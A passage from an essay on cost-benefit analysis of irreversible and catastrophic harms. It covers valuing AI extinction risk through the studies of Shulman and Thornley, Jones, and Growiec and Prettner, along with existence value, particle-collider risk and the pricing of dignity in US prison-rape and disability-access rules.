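The committee has rarely granted exemptions. It approved one in 1979 for a different dam, one in 1992 for logging in northern spotted owl habitat, and one in March 2026 for oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico. The government's marine biologists had found that the oil and gas work was likely to jeopardize Rice's whale, mainly through ship strikes. About 51 of the whales remain, according to a 2022 estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

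The biologists had also identified an alternative that would protect the whale, so the exemption would apparently have failed the ordinary tests. But under another clause, the committee must grant any exemption that the Secretary of Defense finds necessary for national security. Its members generally believed they had no choice, and they voted unanimously to grant the exemption. Environmental groups sued, and in June 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in an appeals court (Law360, *HEALTHY GULF et al v. BURGUM et al*, 2026). In July the administration finalized rules that let officials consider economic and security reasons for leaving land out of a species' protected habitat (Stevenson, *Trump admin gives economic interests more sway over wildlife protections*, 2026).

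The ban on weighing costs has protected species better than three exemptions in nearly fifty years might suggest, because agencies usually change a project instead of asking for an exemption. But when powerful people cared enough about a project, they weighed the costs anyway, or invoked national security and skipped the weighing. Regulators who declared that an AI catastrophe could not be given a dollar value could expect similar pressure, especially as governments regard advanced AI as a matter of national security.

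### What a ruined coast is worth

Analysts can also try to price an irreplaceable thing by asking people what they would pay to keep it. Many people would pay to preserve a wild place they never intend to visit, and economists call the value they place on it existence value. Nobody buys or sells existence value separately, so surveys are almost the only way to measure it. A federal appeals court ruled in 1989 that officials must consider it when they assess damage to natural resources.

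In March of that year the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The state hired the economist Richard Carson and colleagues to estimate the dollar value of the loss to Americans who did not use the area. In early 1991 interviewers questioned people in 1,043 homes across the country. They showed photographs and maps, described the dead birds and otters, and explained that no species would die out and that the wildlife would recover within a few years. They then described a plan to use escort ships to prevent a second similar spill for ten years, and asked whether the respondent would vote for it if it cost the household a single tax payment of $10, $30, $60 or $120. Depending on the answer, the interviewer then asked about a higher or lower sum.

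The median household was willing to pay about $31, which comes to $2.8 billion for roughly 91 million households. In a 2003 reanalysis, Carson and colleagues estimated that the mean was at least about $54, or $4.9 billion in total. A cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's willingness to pay, so it requires the mean, while the median shows what price a majority would vote for. Exxon settled with the federal and state governments in 1991 for about $1 billion, so no court ruled on the survey.

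Exxon also paid for research that attacked the method. In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, economists at MIT, argued in 1994 that people who give such answers are expressing approval of a good cause rather than valuing a particular result, and that using no number would be better than using these. Defenders of the method replied that the experimenters had stopped shoppers in malls instead of interviewing people at home, and had told them that even 200,000 birds were about 2 percent of the population.

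In 1993, a government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that a careful survey could be a starting point for courts assessing damages. The panel called for in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a stated price, reminders of what else people could buy, and evidence that people would pay more to prevent more damage. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010, Richard Bishop and colleagues ran such a survey. They found that the average household would pay $136 to prevent a smaller set of injuries to the Gulf and $153 to prevent a larger set. The larger figure amounted to $17.2 billion for the country.

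These surveys are good enough to show that people value a distant coast at billions of dollars. They are much less reliable for measuring how that value grows with the size of the harm, which is what an analyst of AI catastrophes most needs to know. People who offer the same sum for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 might also offer the same to prevent an epidemic that kills one million people as one that kills a hundred million. The Alaskan survey also described a temporary loss, so its result doesn't measure how much more people would pay to prevent a permanent one.

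### Delay can be permanent too

Companies can use the argument for waiting to oppose regulation, since a power company that installs a scrubber can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. The OECD gives the similar example of fishing boats, which are useless for anything else. In the economics of climate change, the same reasoning has led to opposite conclusions. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, argued that modest cuts in emissions would buy an option to stop warming more cheaply later. Others concluded that governments should spend less now, since the investments might prove unnecessary. Sunstein thinks both have a point and that the answer depends on how large and likely the losses are on each side.

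The 2003 Circular A-4 mainly considers the cost to industry. It says that when waiting would reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, such as a sunk investment, analysts can count the lost option to delay as a cost of regulating immediately. It adds that they must also carefully consider harm to health, safety and the environment during the delay. An agency that followed only the first part of this advice could cite the circular to justify postponing almost any AI rule.

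The costs of the imagined $2 billion rule are mostly reversible, however, because developers could stop paying them if a later administration repealed the rule. The main exception is lost time, since repeal wouldn't help patients who had died while testing delayed a new drug.

Another argument for delay is that later generations will be richer and know more, so they can deal with many problems more easily. This applies to damage that money can repair, but not to losses that wealth can't reverse, such as the extinction of a whale species.

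### Publishing a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the ones people had already downloaded.

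Publishing weights is therefore close to irreversible. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access to the model can watch for misuse, add safeguards or shut the service down. Once the weights are published, users can train the safeguards away. Selling access first and publishing later resembles the case in the last row of the table, if the developer uses the time in between to find out how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

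Withholding a model's weights also has lasting drawbacks. Outside researchers can't examine the model as closely, so some flaws may go unnoticed. Small firms and poorer countries may become dependent on a few suppliers, whose lead could be hard to reverse. A hospital that rents access instead of running its own copy can't keep using the model after the supplier goes bankrupt.

Waiting also fails if someone else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. In the worked example, the harm would then happen anyway and the developer would have lost a year's gain, so waiting would be worth −5 instead of 7. Waiting is therefore better than publishing at once only if the chance of someone else publishing such a model is below one in six. This makes the case for waiting strongest when a model is well ahead of anything already public, and weak when it only matches what people can already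 download.

Governments face the same problem when they wait to regulate. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to gather evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Under this approach, the government could still restrict future models, but it could not retrieve any weights that developers had published while it was gathering evidence.

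## What is it worth to avoid human extinction?

The simplest estimate values each of 340 million Americans at $13 million, which gives the $4,400 trillion already used to test the imagined AI rule. At that value, the $2 billion rule has to lower the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 2.2 million to justify its cost.

The $4,400 trillion figure is better understood as a rate for valuing small changes in extinction risk than as a total price. Similarly, a driver can go 60 miles an hour for one minute, covering one mile, on a road only ten miles long. Nobody could pay the full $4,400 trillion, which is about 150 times what the country produces in a year and more than twenty times everything American households own. Nor is it what people would accept in compensation, since most would presumably refuse any sum to let everyone die.

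An agency pays only for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, which is worth a small part of that total. The AI rule costs about $6 per American, and a person whose value of a statistical life (VSL) is $13 million would pay about $6 to remove a 1 in 2.2 million risk of death. Everyone can afford that, so the calculation makes sense for small reductions in risk, even though the total is absurd as a price for humanity. But the VSL is based on the extra pay people want for taking small risks at work, where their family and country would survive the accident, so it may well be too low for extinction.

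### How safe does a collider have to be?

Physicists argued about the acceptable chance of ending the world long before anyone wrote rules for AI. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe later suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" (Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

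The question came up again around 2000 with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that a collision might create a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched until it consumed the Earth. Two teams of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this could not happen. They also calculated upper limits on its probability, based on the Moon and stars having survived similar natural collisions for billions of years. One team's main limit was 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years. The other team's most cautious limit was about 1 in 100,000.

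Both teams at first described such limits as reassuring enough on their own. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied them by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths from the first limit and up to 60,000 from the second. He argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so the limits alone could not justify running the collider. He stressed that the true probability might still be zero, and he did not assess the theoretical arguments. The second team withdrew its reassuring language after his criticism. A leading member of the first team called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

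Kent compared the collider with British limits for radioactive waste instead of using dollar values. Those limits allow at most a one in a million yearly risk of an event that would kill about five people. The same standard would limit the yearly risk of killing 6 billion people to about 1 in 10^15. That may be too strict to follow in practice, since the yearly chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth is about ten million times higher. Kent acknowledges the worry that such limits would stop many other activities, but he thinks more research could have given much lower upper bounds on RHIC's risk.

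In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner estimated the collider's costs and benefits in dollars, including the risk of human extinction. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) sets out his calculation. Posner valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by 6 billion people, and doubled the result to allow for future generations. This put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in a million over ten years, so the expected loss was $500 million. The collider would cost $1.7 billion and bring research benefits of $2.1 billion, based on a yearly figure that Posner admitted he had "plucked" out of the air. With the expected loss from extinction included, the project's costs exceeded its benefits by $100 million.

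The table changes the value of a life and leaves Posner's other numbers alone.

| Value per life | Discounted cost of extinction | Expected loss from the collider | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $350 trillion | $350 million | Gain of $50 million |
| $40,000 | $400 trillion | $400 million | Zero |
| $50,000 (Posner) | $500 trillion | $500 million | Loss of $100 million |
| $5 million | $50,000 trillion | $50 billion | Loss of $49.6 billion |

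Johnson made the same point with a bigger swing. He lowered the value of a life to $35,000 and raised the research benefits to $350 million a year, both of which he considered as reasonable as Posner's choices. The collider then came out $1.1 billion ahead. (His total also leaves out the doubling for future generations, but restoring it would lower the gain only to about $950 million.)

Wage studies at the time gave about $5 million per life. Posner used a hundredth of that because he thought people would demand almost nothing to bear a minuscule risk. But in the standard theory, the amount people want per unit of risk levels off as the risk shrinks instead of falling towards zero. Johnson objects that a dead person is equally dead however unlikely the accident was, and that people who ignore tiny risks are making a mistake that an analyst shouldn't copy. Posner was also inconsistent. In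 a talk that Reason reported, he priced a terrorist plague that would kill 100 million Americans at $7 million a life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1,000 trillion. That is more than his figure for the extinction of everyone, though the plague would kill only one in sixty of the world's people.

If each life is valued at $5 million, small changes to the research benefits no longer matter, and RHIC is worth running only if the chance of disaster over ten years is below 1 in 125 million. The first team's main upper limit on that chance, 1 in 50 million, isn't quite low enough to show this, so the case for running RHIC had to rest on the theoretical arguments.

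### A package for people alive today

The best-known calculation that includes AI is in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They ask whether the US government should pay for a package of protections against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Their calculation covers any event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity recovers.

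They take their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of catastrophe over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together the risks total about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. On these estimates, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

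The package includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

1. A catastrophe kills at least five in nine people, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
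2. For 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting for ten years at 7 percent leaves $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit is still $517 billion even if we ignore everyone born later. Shulman and Thornley made most of these choices to be cautious. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

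They support the figure of 0.1 percentage points mainly with a thought experiment. Across a thousand versions of the present world, differing in everything we are unsure about, they argue that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one. That sounds modest, at about a twentieth of the total risk, but they admit they do not fully defend it. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion on one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

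The AI measures have no such record, but they cost at most $10 billion of the package. On the cautious assumptions, they would break even if they lowered the risk over the decade by only about 1 in 65,000.

### Jones's share of GDP

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone and reaches much larger sums. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. He writes that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, and that a comparable effort might therefore be worthwhile.

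In his model, people split their income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and spending on safety makes extinction less likely. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

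Jones's full model gives a higher figure. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending barely reduced it. He has since put the minimum at 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and told Stanford's business school in an interview that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026).

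These results look too high given Jones's own inputs. He calculates that a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of death, which values a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person but removes only a third of that risk, a reduction worth about $33,000. The model seems to count only one of the ten years of spending as a cost. If that is right, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero unless the risk is above about 2.5 percent or spending reduces it more effectively than he assumes.

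Spending to reduce the risk could easily achieve more than Jones's baseline assumes. In that baseline, $3.1 trillion over ten years lowers the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points from $400 billion, about twenty times as much per dollar, though for a wider set of dangers. Neither figure is based on measurement. The first few billion dollars would probably reduce the risk far more per dollar than the average in Jones's model, because so few people have worked on the problem. The disagreement about how much the money can reduce the risk affects the result much more than the choice between $7 million and $13 million per life.

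### Setting the gains from AI against the risk

Jones assumes that companies will build powerful AI anyway and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. A government that is considering slowing or stopping AI also has to count the benefits people would lose.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose between two worlds. In one, AI never takes control and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, as it has in the past. In the other, AI takes over the economy. It might have the wrong goals and kill everyone at once, but otherwise consumption grows by 30 percent a year indefinitely. They ask what chance of extinction would make the two worlds equally good.

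The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They measure satisfaction from consumption *C* as

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ has the same role as η in the Ramsey formula. A higher θ means that people get less out of each further increase in wealth. With future satisfaction discounted at 3 percent a year, the results are:

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
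|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent |
| 2 | About 0.001 percent |

When θ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how satisfied anyone can be, however rich they become. At θ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, ordinary growth already provides 99.72 percent of the welfare that the AI boom would, so the boom is not worth more than a 0.28 percent risk of extinction. At θ = 1 there is no ceiling, and the planner will accept a nearly even chance of extinction. Economists estimate θ from behavior such as how people work and save, which is very different from deciding how much risk of extinction to accept. Growiec and Prettner concede that their results need "due caution" for this reason.

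They also calculate what the planner would pay to make AI safe. At θ = 1, avoiding a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of all consumption every year, forever. Giving up that much would keep people only about seven years behind where they could have been, because consumption rises eightfold in about seven years at 30 percent growth.

Growiec and Prettner expect capable AI that stays under human control to speed up growth somewhat, but their calculation holds growth in the safe world at the historical rate. This makes the gamble look better than it should. With faster growth in the safe world, the acceptable risk would be below 0.28 percent.

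AI might also save lives, which count for more than money when weighed against the risk of extinction. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but a life saved from cancer offsets a life lost to an AI disaster one for one. In an earlier paper, Jones found that relatively large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

A rough example shows why. About 3 million Americans die each year. Suppose advanced AI would lead to cures that halved that number. Each year's delay would then cost 1.5 million lives, as many expected deaths as a 0.44 percent chance of killing all 340 million Americans. Someone who cared only about people alive today should accept a year's delay only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.44 points. (The threshold would be lower if they counted years of life, since most of those who die are old.)

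On the same assumption, if the safety tests in the $2 billion rule delayed the cures by one week, about 29,000 people would die, at a cost of $375 billion. The rule would then have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 12,000 to break even, instead of 1 in 2.2 million. Halving mortality is an optimistic assumption, and most of the models that the rule would delay wouldn't cure anything. But an analyst who counts speculative disasters ought to count speculative cures too.

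AI could also reduce other threats to humanity's survival, for example by designing vaccines. Growiec and Prettner doubt that this changes much. The natural risk of extinction is so low that humanity could expect to last hundreds of thousands of years without AI, and AI could also help someone design a pathogen.

The three studies answer different questions, so their results aren't rival estimates of one number.

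| | Shulman and Thornley | Jones | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the US fund a package against three dangers? | What share of GDP should go to AI safety? | What risk is worth taking for faster growth? |
| Disaster | At least 5 billion deaths | Everyone dies | Everyone dies |
| Chance of it | 1.85% a decade | 1% over the next decade | Solved for; 10% when pricing safety |
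| Value of life | $7 million, up to $11.8 million | $10 million | No set price; follows from θ |
| Effect of spending | At least 0.1 points for under $400 billion | A year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk | Removes the whole risk |
| Yearly discount rate | 7%, or 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Main result | Benefit of $646 billion | 15.8% of GDP a year | Accept no more than 0.28% |

### People not yet born

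Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Some philosophers think preventing those lives harms nobody, because a person who never exists can't miss anything. Others think a future full of good lives is far better than an empty one, so losing it could be much worse than 8 billion deaths. Kent suggests that people can find out which view they hold by asking whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone.

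People's answers aren't very stable. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

An analyst who does count future people can get almost any total by choosing the discount rate. At a constant rate *r*, all future years together count for about 1/*r* years at present value, which is about 14 years at 7 percent and 50 years at 2 percent. If humanity could survive for another billion years, its future would count for about 20 million times as much with no discounting as at 2 percent.

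The usual reasons for discounting money don't apply well to lives. Money can earn interest, and a dollar means less to people who are richer, but neither fact makes a life in 2300 worth less to the person living it. The British radiation guidelines that Kent used give future people at least the same protection as people alive now. Discounting can also lead to conclusions that few people would accept. At 3 percent and θ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would choose an AI boom certain to end in human extinction, as long as the end came at least 196 years later. At 0.2 percent, the planner would accept it only if extinction were more than 3,500 years away.

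The chance that something else will wipe out humanity first is one reason for discounting that does apply to lives. If other dangers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, preventing an AI disaster would give humanity only about another 1,000 years on average.

Authors account for future people in very different ways. Posner doubles his total. Jones adds one future generation, equal in size to the present one, which raises his baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Kent assumes a population of about 10 billion for the next billion years, or 10^17 future lives, which lowers the yearly risk he considers acceptable from 1 in 10^15 to 1 in 10^22. Johnson multiplies $129,000 per year of life by 6 billion people and 5 billion years to get almost $4 septillion ($4 × 10^24).

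Shulman and Thornley think governments should not use totals that count future people, although both sympathize with longtermism, the view that the long-run future deserves special concern. They say the argument for counting future people "overshoots". If the loss of the future is overwhelmingly bad, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilization, even if the colonies reduced the risk only slightly. No democratic government could keep that up. They also argue that a government would gain little by going this far, because the most effective protections already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

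One approach counts the future only as far as living people care about it. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. This is consistent with how agencies treat existence value, such as what people would pay to protect a coast they'll never visit. Under this method, if people stopped caring about their descendants, the loss of every future generation would count for nothing. That is a flaw in the method as ethics, but the method is easier to defend as a rule for spending taxpayers' money.

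### When tiny probabilities take over

Very large totals also let tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide everything, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If 10^17 lives are at stake, a 1 in 10^15 chance of saving them is worth 100 expected lives. A group with a far-fetched plan to prevent extinction would then deserve funding ahead of a hospital programme certain to save 99 people. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10^15 from one of 1 in 10^18, or from zero, so the money would go to whoever claimed the highest stakes.

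The problem is worst when the loss is infinite, as in the dismal theorem. Johnson illustrates this with the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole. Physicists had concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The expected loss is zero if that means a probability of zero, but infinite if it means one in a trillion and the end of the world is infinitely bad. In the second case, no benefit could justify switching the collider on.

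Tiny probabilities can also count either for or against a rule. As Kent notes, a physics experiment has a minute chance of leading to a discovery that saves a vast number of future lives. An AI rule might prevent extinction, or it might delay an invention that would have prevented extinction from another cause. An analyst who counts chances this small has to count all of them, and nobody knows whether together they favor the rule or weigh against it.

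If officials ignored any risk with a probability below some cut-off, say one in a million, then 10,000 companies could each take a risk of one in two million and regulators would ignore all of these risks, even though together they would add up to 0.5 percent. A cut-off therefore has to apply to the combined probability of similar risks, and someone has to decide which risks are similar.

Counting only people alive today avoids most of the trouble. With $4,400 trillion at stake, a 1 in 10^15 chance of preventing extinction is worth $4.40. The total is large enough to justify serious spending on one-in-a-million risks, but too small for a far-fetched scenario to outweigh everything else.

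### Is the total meaningless?

Some critics reject the whole exercise. A writer for Mises Daily, a free-market publication, called Posner's $600 trillion figure perhaps the greatest unintentional "reductio ad absurdum" of the economic approach to law. Johnson objects more carefully, accepting that governments have good reasons to price lives when they regulate ordinary risks or set budgets. He thinks those reasons don't apply to extinction. One can argue that the loss is infinite, since nothing would be left to trade it for, or that it is zero, since a sudden end would leave nobody to suffer or grieve and American courts generally award no damages for death itself. He concludes that the calculation does little to help decide whether a court should stop a particle collider. He would have judges look instead at the people behind the safety claims, asking how new their theory is, whether their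 careers depend on the answer, and how often their field has been wrong.

Those are good questions to ask about an AI company's safety claims too, but a government can't use them to work out how much to spend. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, defends cost-benefit analysis in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He accepts that economists' methods suit small changes and known risks better than extinction, but argues that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would "deprive us of a disciplined way" to consider the scale of the loss.

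Johnson is right that the total is meaningless as a price for humanity, and his reworking of Posner's figures shows that a close result should carry little weight. His objection is weaker for a cheap rule. If the agency cut its value of a life by nine-tenths, to $1.3 million, the $2 billion rule would have to lower the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 220,000 to break even, instead of 1 in 2.2 million. That reduction is less than a tenth of the yearly risk even on the superforecasters' low estimate, though it is still too small to measure.

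## Can violations of rights and dignity be priced?

The imagined AI rule would also protect people from wrongs, such as racial bias in hiring software. An agency can often count these wrongs, but it still has to decide whether each one has a dollar value.

Executive Order 13563 lists human dignity among the values that are "difficult or impossible to quantify" and allows agencies to describe them in words instead. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 told agencies not to treat willingness to pay as a full measure of the value of dignity, civil rights and liberties. That instruction ceased to apply in 2025, along with the rest of the revision. The Justice Department had already faced the problem of valuing dignity in a 2010 rule on access for disabled people and a 2012 rule on sexual abuse in prisons.

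### A dollar value for sexual assault

Congress passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act in 2003 and told the attorney general to write national standards. The Department of Justice's *National Standards to Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012) took effect on August 20 of that year and cover staffing, cameras, training, searches, outside audits and care for victims. The act gives states an incentive to adopt the standards, but the department can't force them to.

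The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) estimated that more than 209,000 people were sexually abused in American prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008. It calculated two values for the most serious assaults on adults, $310,000 and $480,000 per victim.

The lower value comes from a survey by Mark Cohen and colleagues. They asked people whether they would vote for a measure that would prevent one in ten crimes of a given type in their community and cost each household a stated sum. From the answers, they calculated that communities would pay $237,000 to prevent one rape or sexual assault, or about $310,000 in 2011 prices.

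The higher value is based mostly on jury awards and settlements. Ted Miller and colleagues had estimated for the state of Minnesota that the rape of an adult costs about $202,000. Only about $30,000 of that was for things like medical care, lost work and prosecution. The other $171,000 was for suffering and lost quality of life, which they estimated from those awards and settlements. The department then adjusted the figures for prison, for example by doubling the cost of therapy because prisoners are more likely to have a mental illness already. These changes added only a few thousand dollars, so most of the rise to $480,000 must come from the allowance for repeated assaults. The value for juveniles was $675,000.

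The department also valued less serious abuse. These are its figures for adults in prisons and jails:

| Type of abuse | Victims in 2008 | Value per victim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconsensual sex acts with force, injury or many repetitions | 78,500 | $310,000 or $480,000 | $24.6 billion or $37.8 billion |
| Other nonconsensual sex acts | 20,200 | $160,000 | $3.2 billion |
| "Willing" sex with staff | 33,100 | $160,000 | $5.5 billion |
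| Sexual touching with force, injury or many repetitions | 15,800 | $5,200 | $83 million |
| Other sexual touching, including by staff | 51,300 | $600 | $31 million |

To get the $600, officials took $270 from Miller's work, doubled it because a prisoner can't escape the abuser, and adjusted for inflation. They assumed that these victims on average feel embarrassed or humiliated but are not traumatized. Such victims account for a quarter of the adults in the table but less than a thousandth of the total value. The figures measure how badly the abuse injures someone, so they give almost no weight to the wrong when the injury is slight.

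Full compliance across the country would cost $468.5 million a year. Using its preferred values, the department calculated that the standards would break even if they spared 1,671 people a year, about 0.8 percent of the 2008 total. Under its other methods, the break-even number was as high as 2,329. The department did not estimate how many people the standards would spare, but thought it reasonable to expect at least that many.

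With a threshold this low, the exact dollar value of an assault hardly matters. If every value were half as large, the standards would still have to spare only about 3,300 people, or 1.6 percent of the total. Congress had also set a limit that doesn't depend on the value of an assault, forbidding standards that would impose "substantial additional costs" on prisons. The department concluded that the $468.5 million was not substantial because it was 0.6 percent of the $79.5 billion that the country spent on corrections in 2008.

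### Would people pay less to protect a prisoner?

Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, write that regulators used a survey by Cohen to conclude that Americans outside prison would pay over $300,000 to eliminate a case of prison rape. The survey had asked people about crime in their own communities, not about prisoners. The Department of Justice acknowledged this and considered whether people might pay less to protect an inmate. It refused to lower the figure, partly because it had no data on that question and partly because Congress had passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act to counter the habit of taking prison rape for granted.

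I think that was the right decision, though it means that the figure isn't purely a report of what people want.

 It rests on a judgement that an inmate's safety counts as much as anyone else's, which officials made before doing any arithmetic.

One organization wanted the $310,000 figure doubled, because a government that locks people up has a special duty to protect them. The department accepted that rape in prison has "a constitutional dimension" that the same crime elsewhere lacks, since deliberate indifference to the risk violates the ban on cruel and unusual punishment. But it found no evidence for any particular increase, so the figure includes nothing for the constitutional violation.

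Another weakness of Cohen's survey is that interviewers didn't tell people how common each crime was, so respondents couldn't know how many rapes a 10% reduction would prevent. Researchers calculate a value per crime by dividing the amount people would pay by the number of crimes prevented. If respondents imagined half as many rapes as the researchers counted, the calculated value per rape would be half what respondents had in mind.

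The department used four pages to describe the benefits it had not priced. It said the standards would reduce fear among inmates who are never assaulted, and among their families. Staff would work in safer prisons, and fewer people would bring infections home. The department also wrote that constitutional rights express "our country's deepest commitments to human dignity and equality", and that these values "stand paramount" in thinking about the unpriced benefits. A coalition of religious leaders had suggested including a moral benefit to society. The department found this plausible but too abstract for the main text, and put it in a footnote.

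A think tank complained that the department had undervalued the unpriced benefits. Officials replied that it was unclear how they could have underestimated benefits whose value nobody can estimate. This is a poor answer, because an agency can give a benefit too little weight in its decision without assigning it a number. It did no harm here only because the priced benefits were already enough.

A better objection came from the commission that had drafted the first version of the standards. It argued that money a prison spends to meet its existing constitutional duties shouldn't count as an additional cost. The department replied that it couldn't tell which of more than 13,000 facilities were breaking the law, since violations often come to light only after an assault. That difficulty is real, but the commission's principle seems sound. The law already bars employers from rejecting applicants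 because of race, so part of what they would spend on checking hiring software for bias is the cost of obeying that law.

### Five cents a visit

Many wheelchair users move onto a toilet from the side, which is safer than other ways and often lets them do it without help. The 2010 disability access rules require enough floor space for this in single-user toilet rooms. In its overview of the rules, the Department of Justice estimated that their benefits would exceed their costs by $9.3 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. That figure includes only the benefits of using a building, valued mainly by the time people would save, and leaves out freedom from embarrassment and segregation.

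An expert panel thought the extra floor space would save a user about five and a half minutes per visit. The Department of Justice valued that time at just under $10 an hour, or about 90 cents a visit. On these terms the toilet requirements failed, as their costs exceeded their priced benefits. In the Department of Justice's *Additional benefits of water closet clearance standards*, officials therefore asked what the unpriced benefits would have to be worth:

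| | Door swings out | Door swings in |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost beyond the priced benefits | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Yearly visits by people who would benefit | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Needed value per visit | Just under 5 cents | About $2.20 |

The department judged that 5 cents was far less than disabled people would pay for safety, independence and "the avoidance of stigma and humiliation". It thought $2.20 was about right, though probably too low. It cited its experience, not a survey, for both judgements.

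Few people would dispute the first judgement, and break-even analysis is most useful for judgements like it. But the second column shows a problem with applying it to rights. The required value is about 46 times as high, mainly because far fewer people use those rooms. Being unable to use a toilet without help is no less humiliating when few others share the problem. Dividing the cost by the number of people protected will always make it hardest to justify protecting small minorities, who often need the protection of a right most.

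### Online harms in Britain

The British government priced only some of the harms in its 2022 impact assessment of the Online Safety Bill, which requires internet platforms to protect users from illegal and harmful content. It estimated that the law would cost about £2.5 billion over ten years, mostly for moderating content, and asked how much harm the law would have to prevent to pay for itself. It priced harms that correspond to criminal offences, such as child sexual abuse, stalking and hate crime. It did not price others, including content that encourages self-harm, and it discussed the possible damage to free expression and privacy without pricing it.

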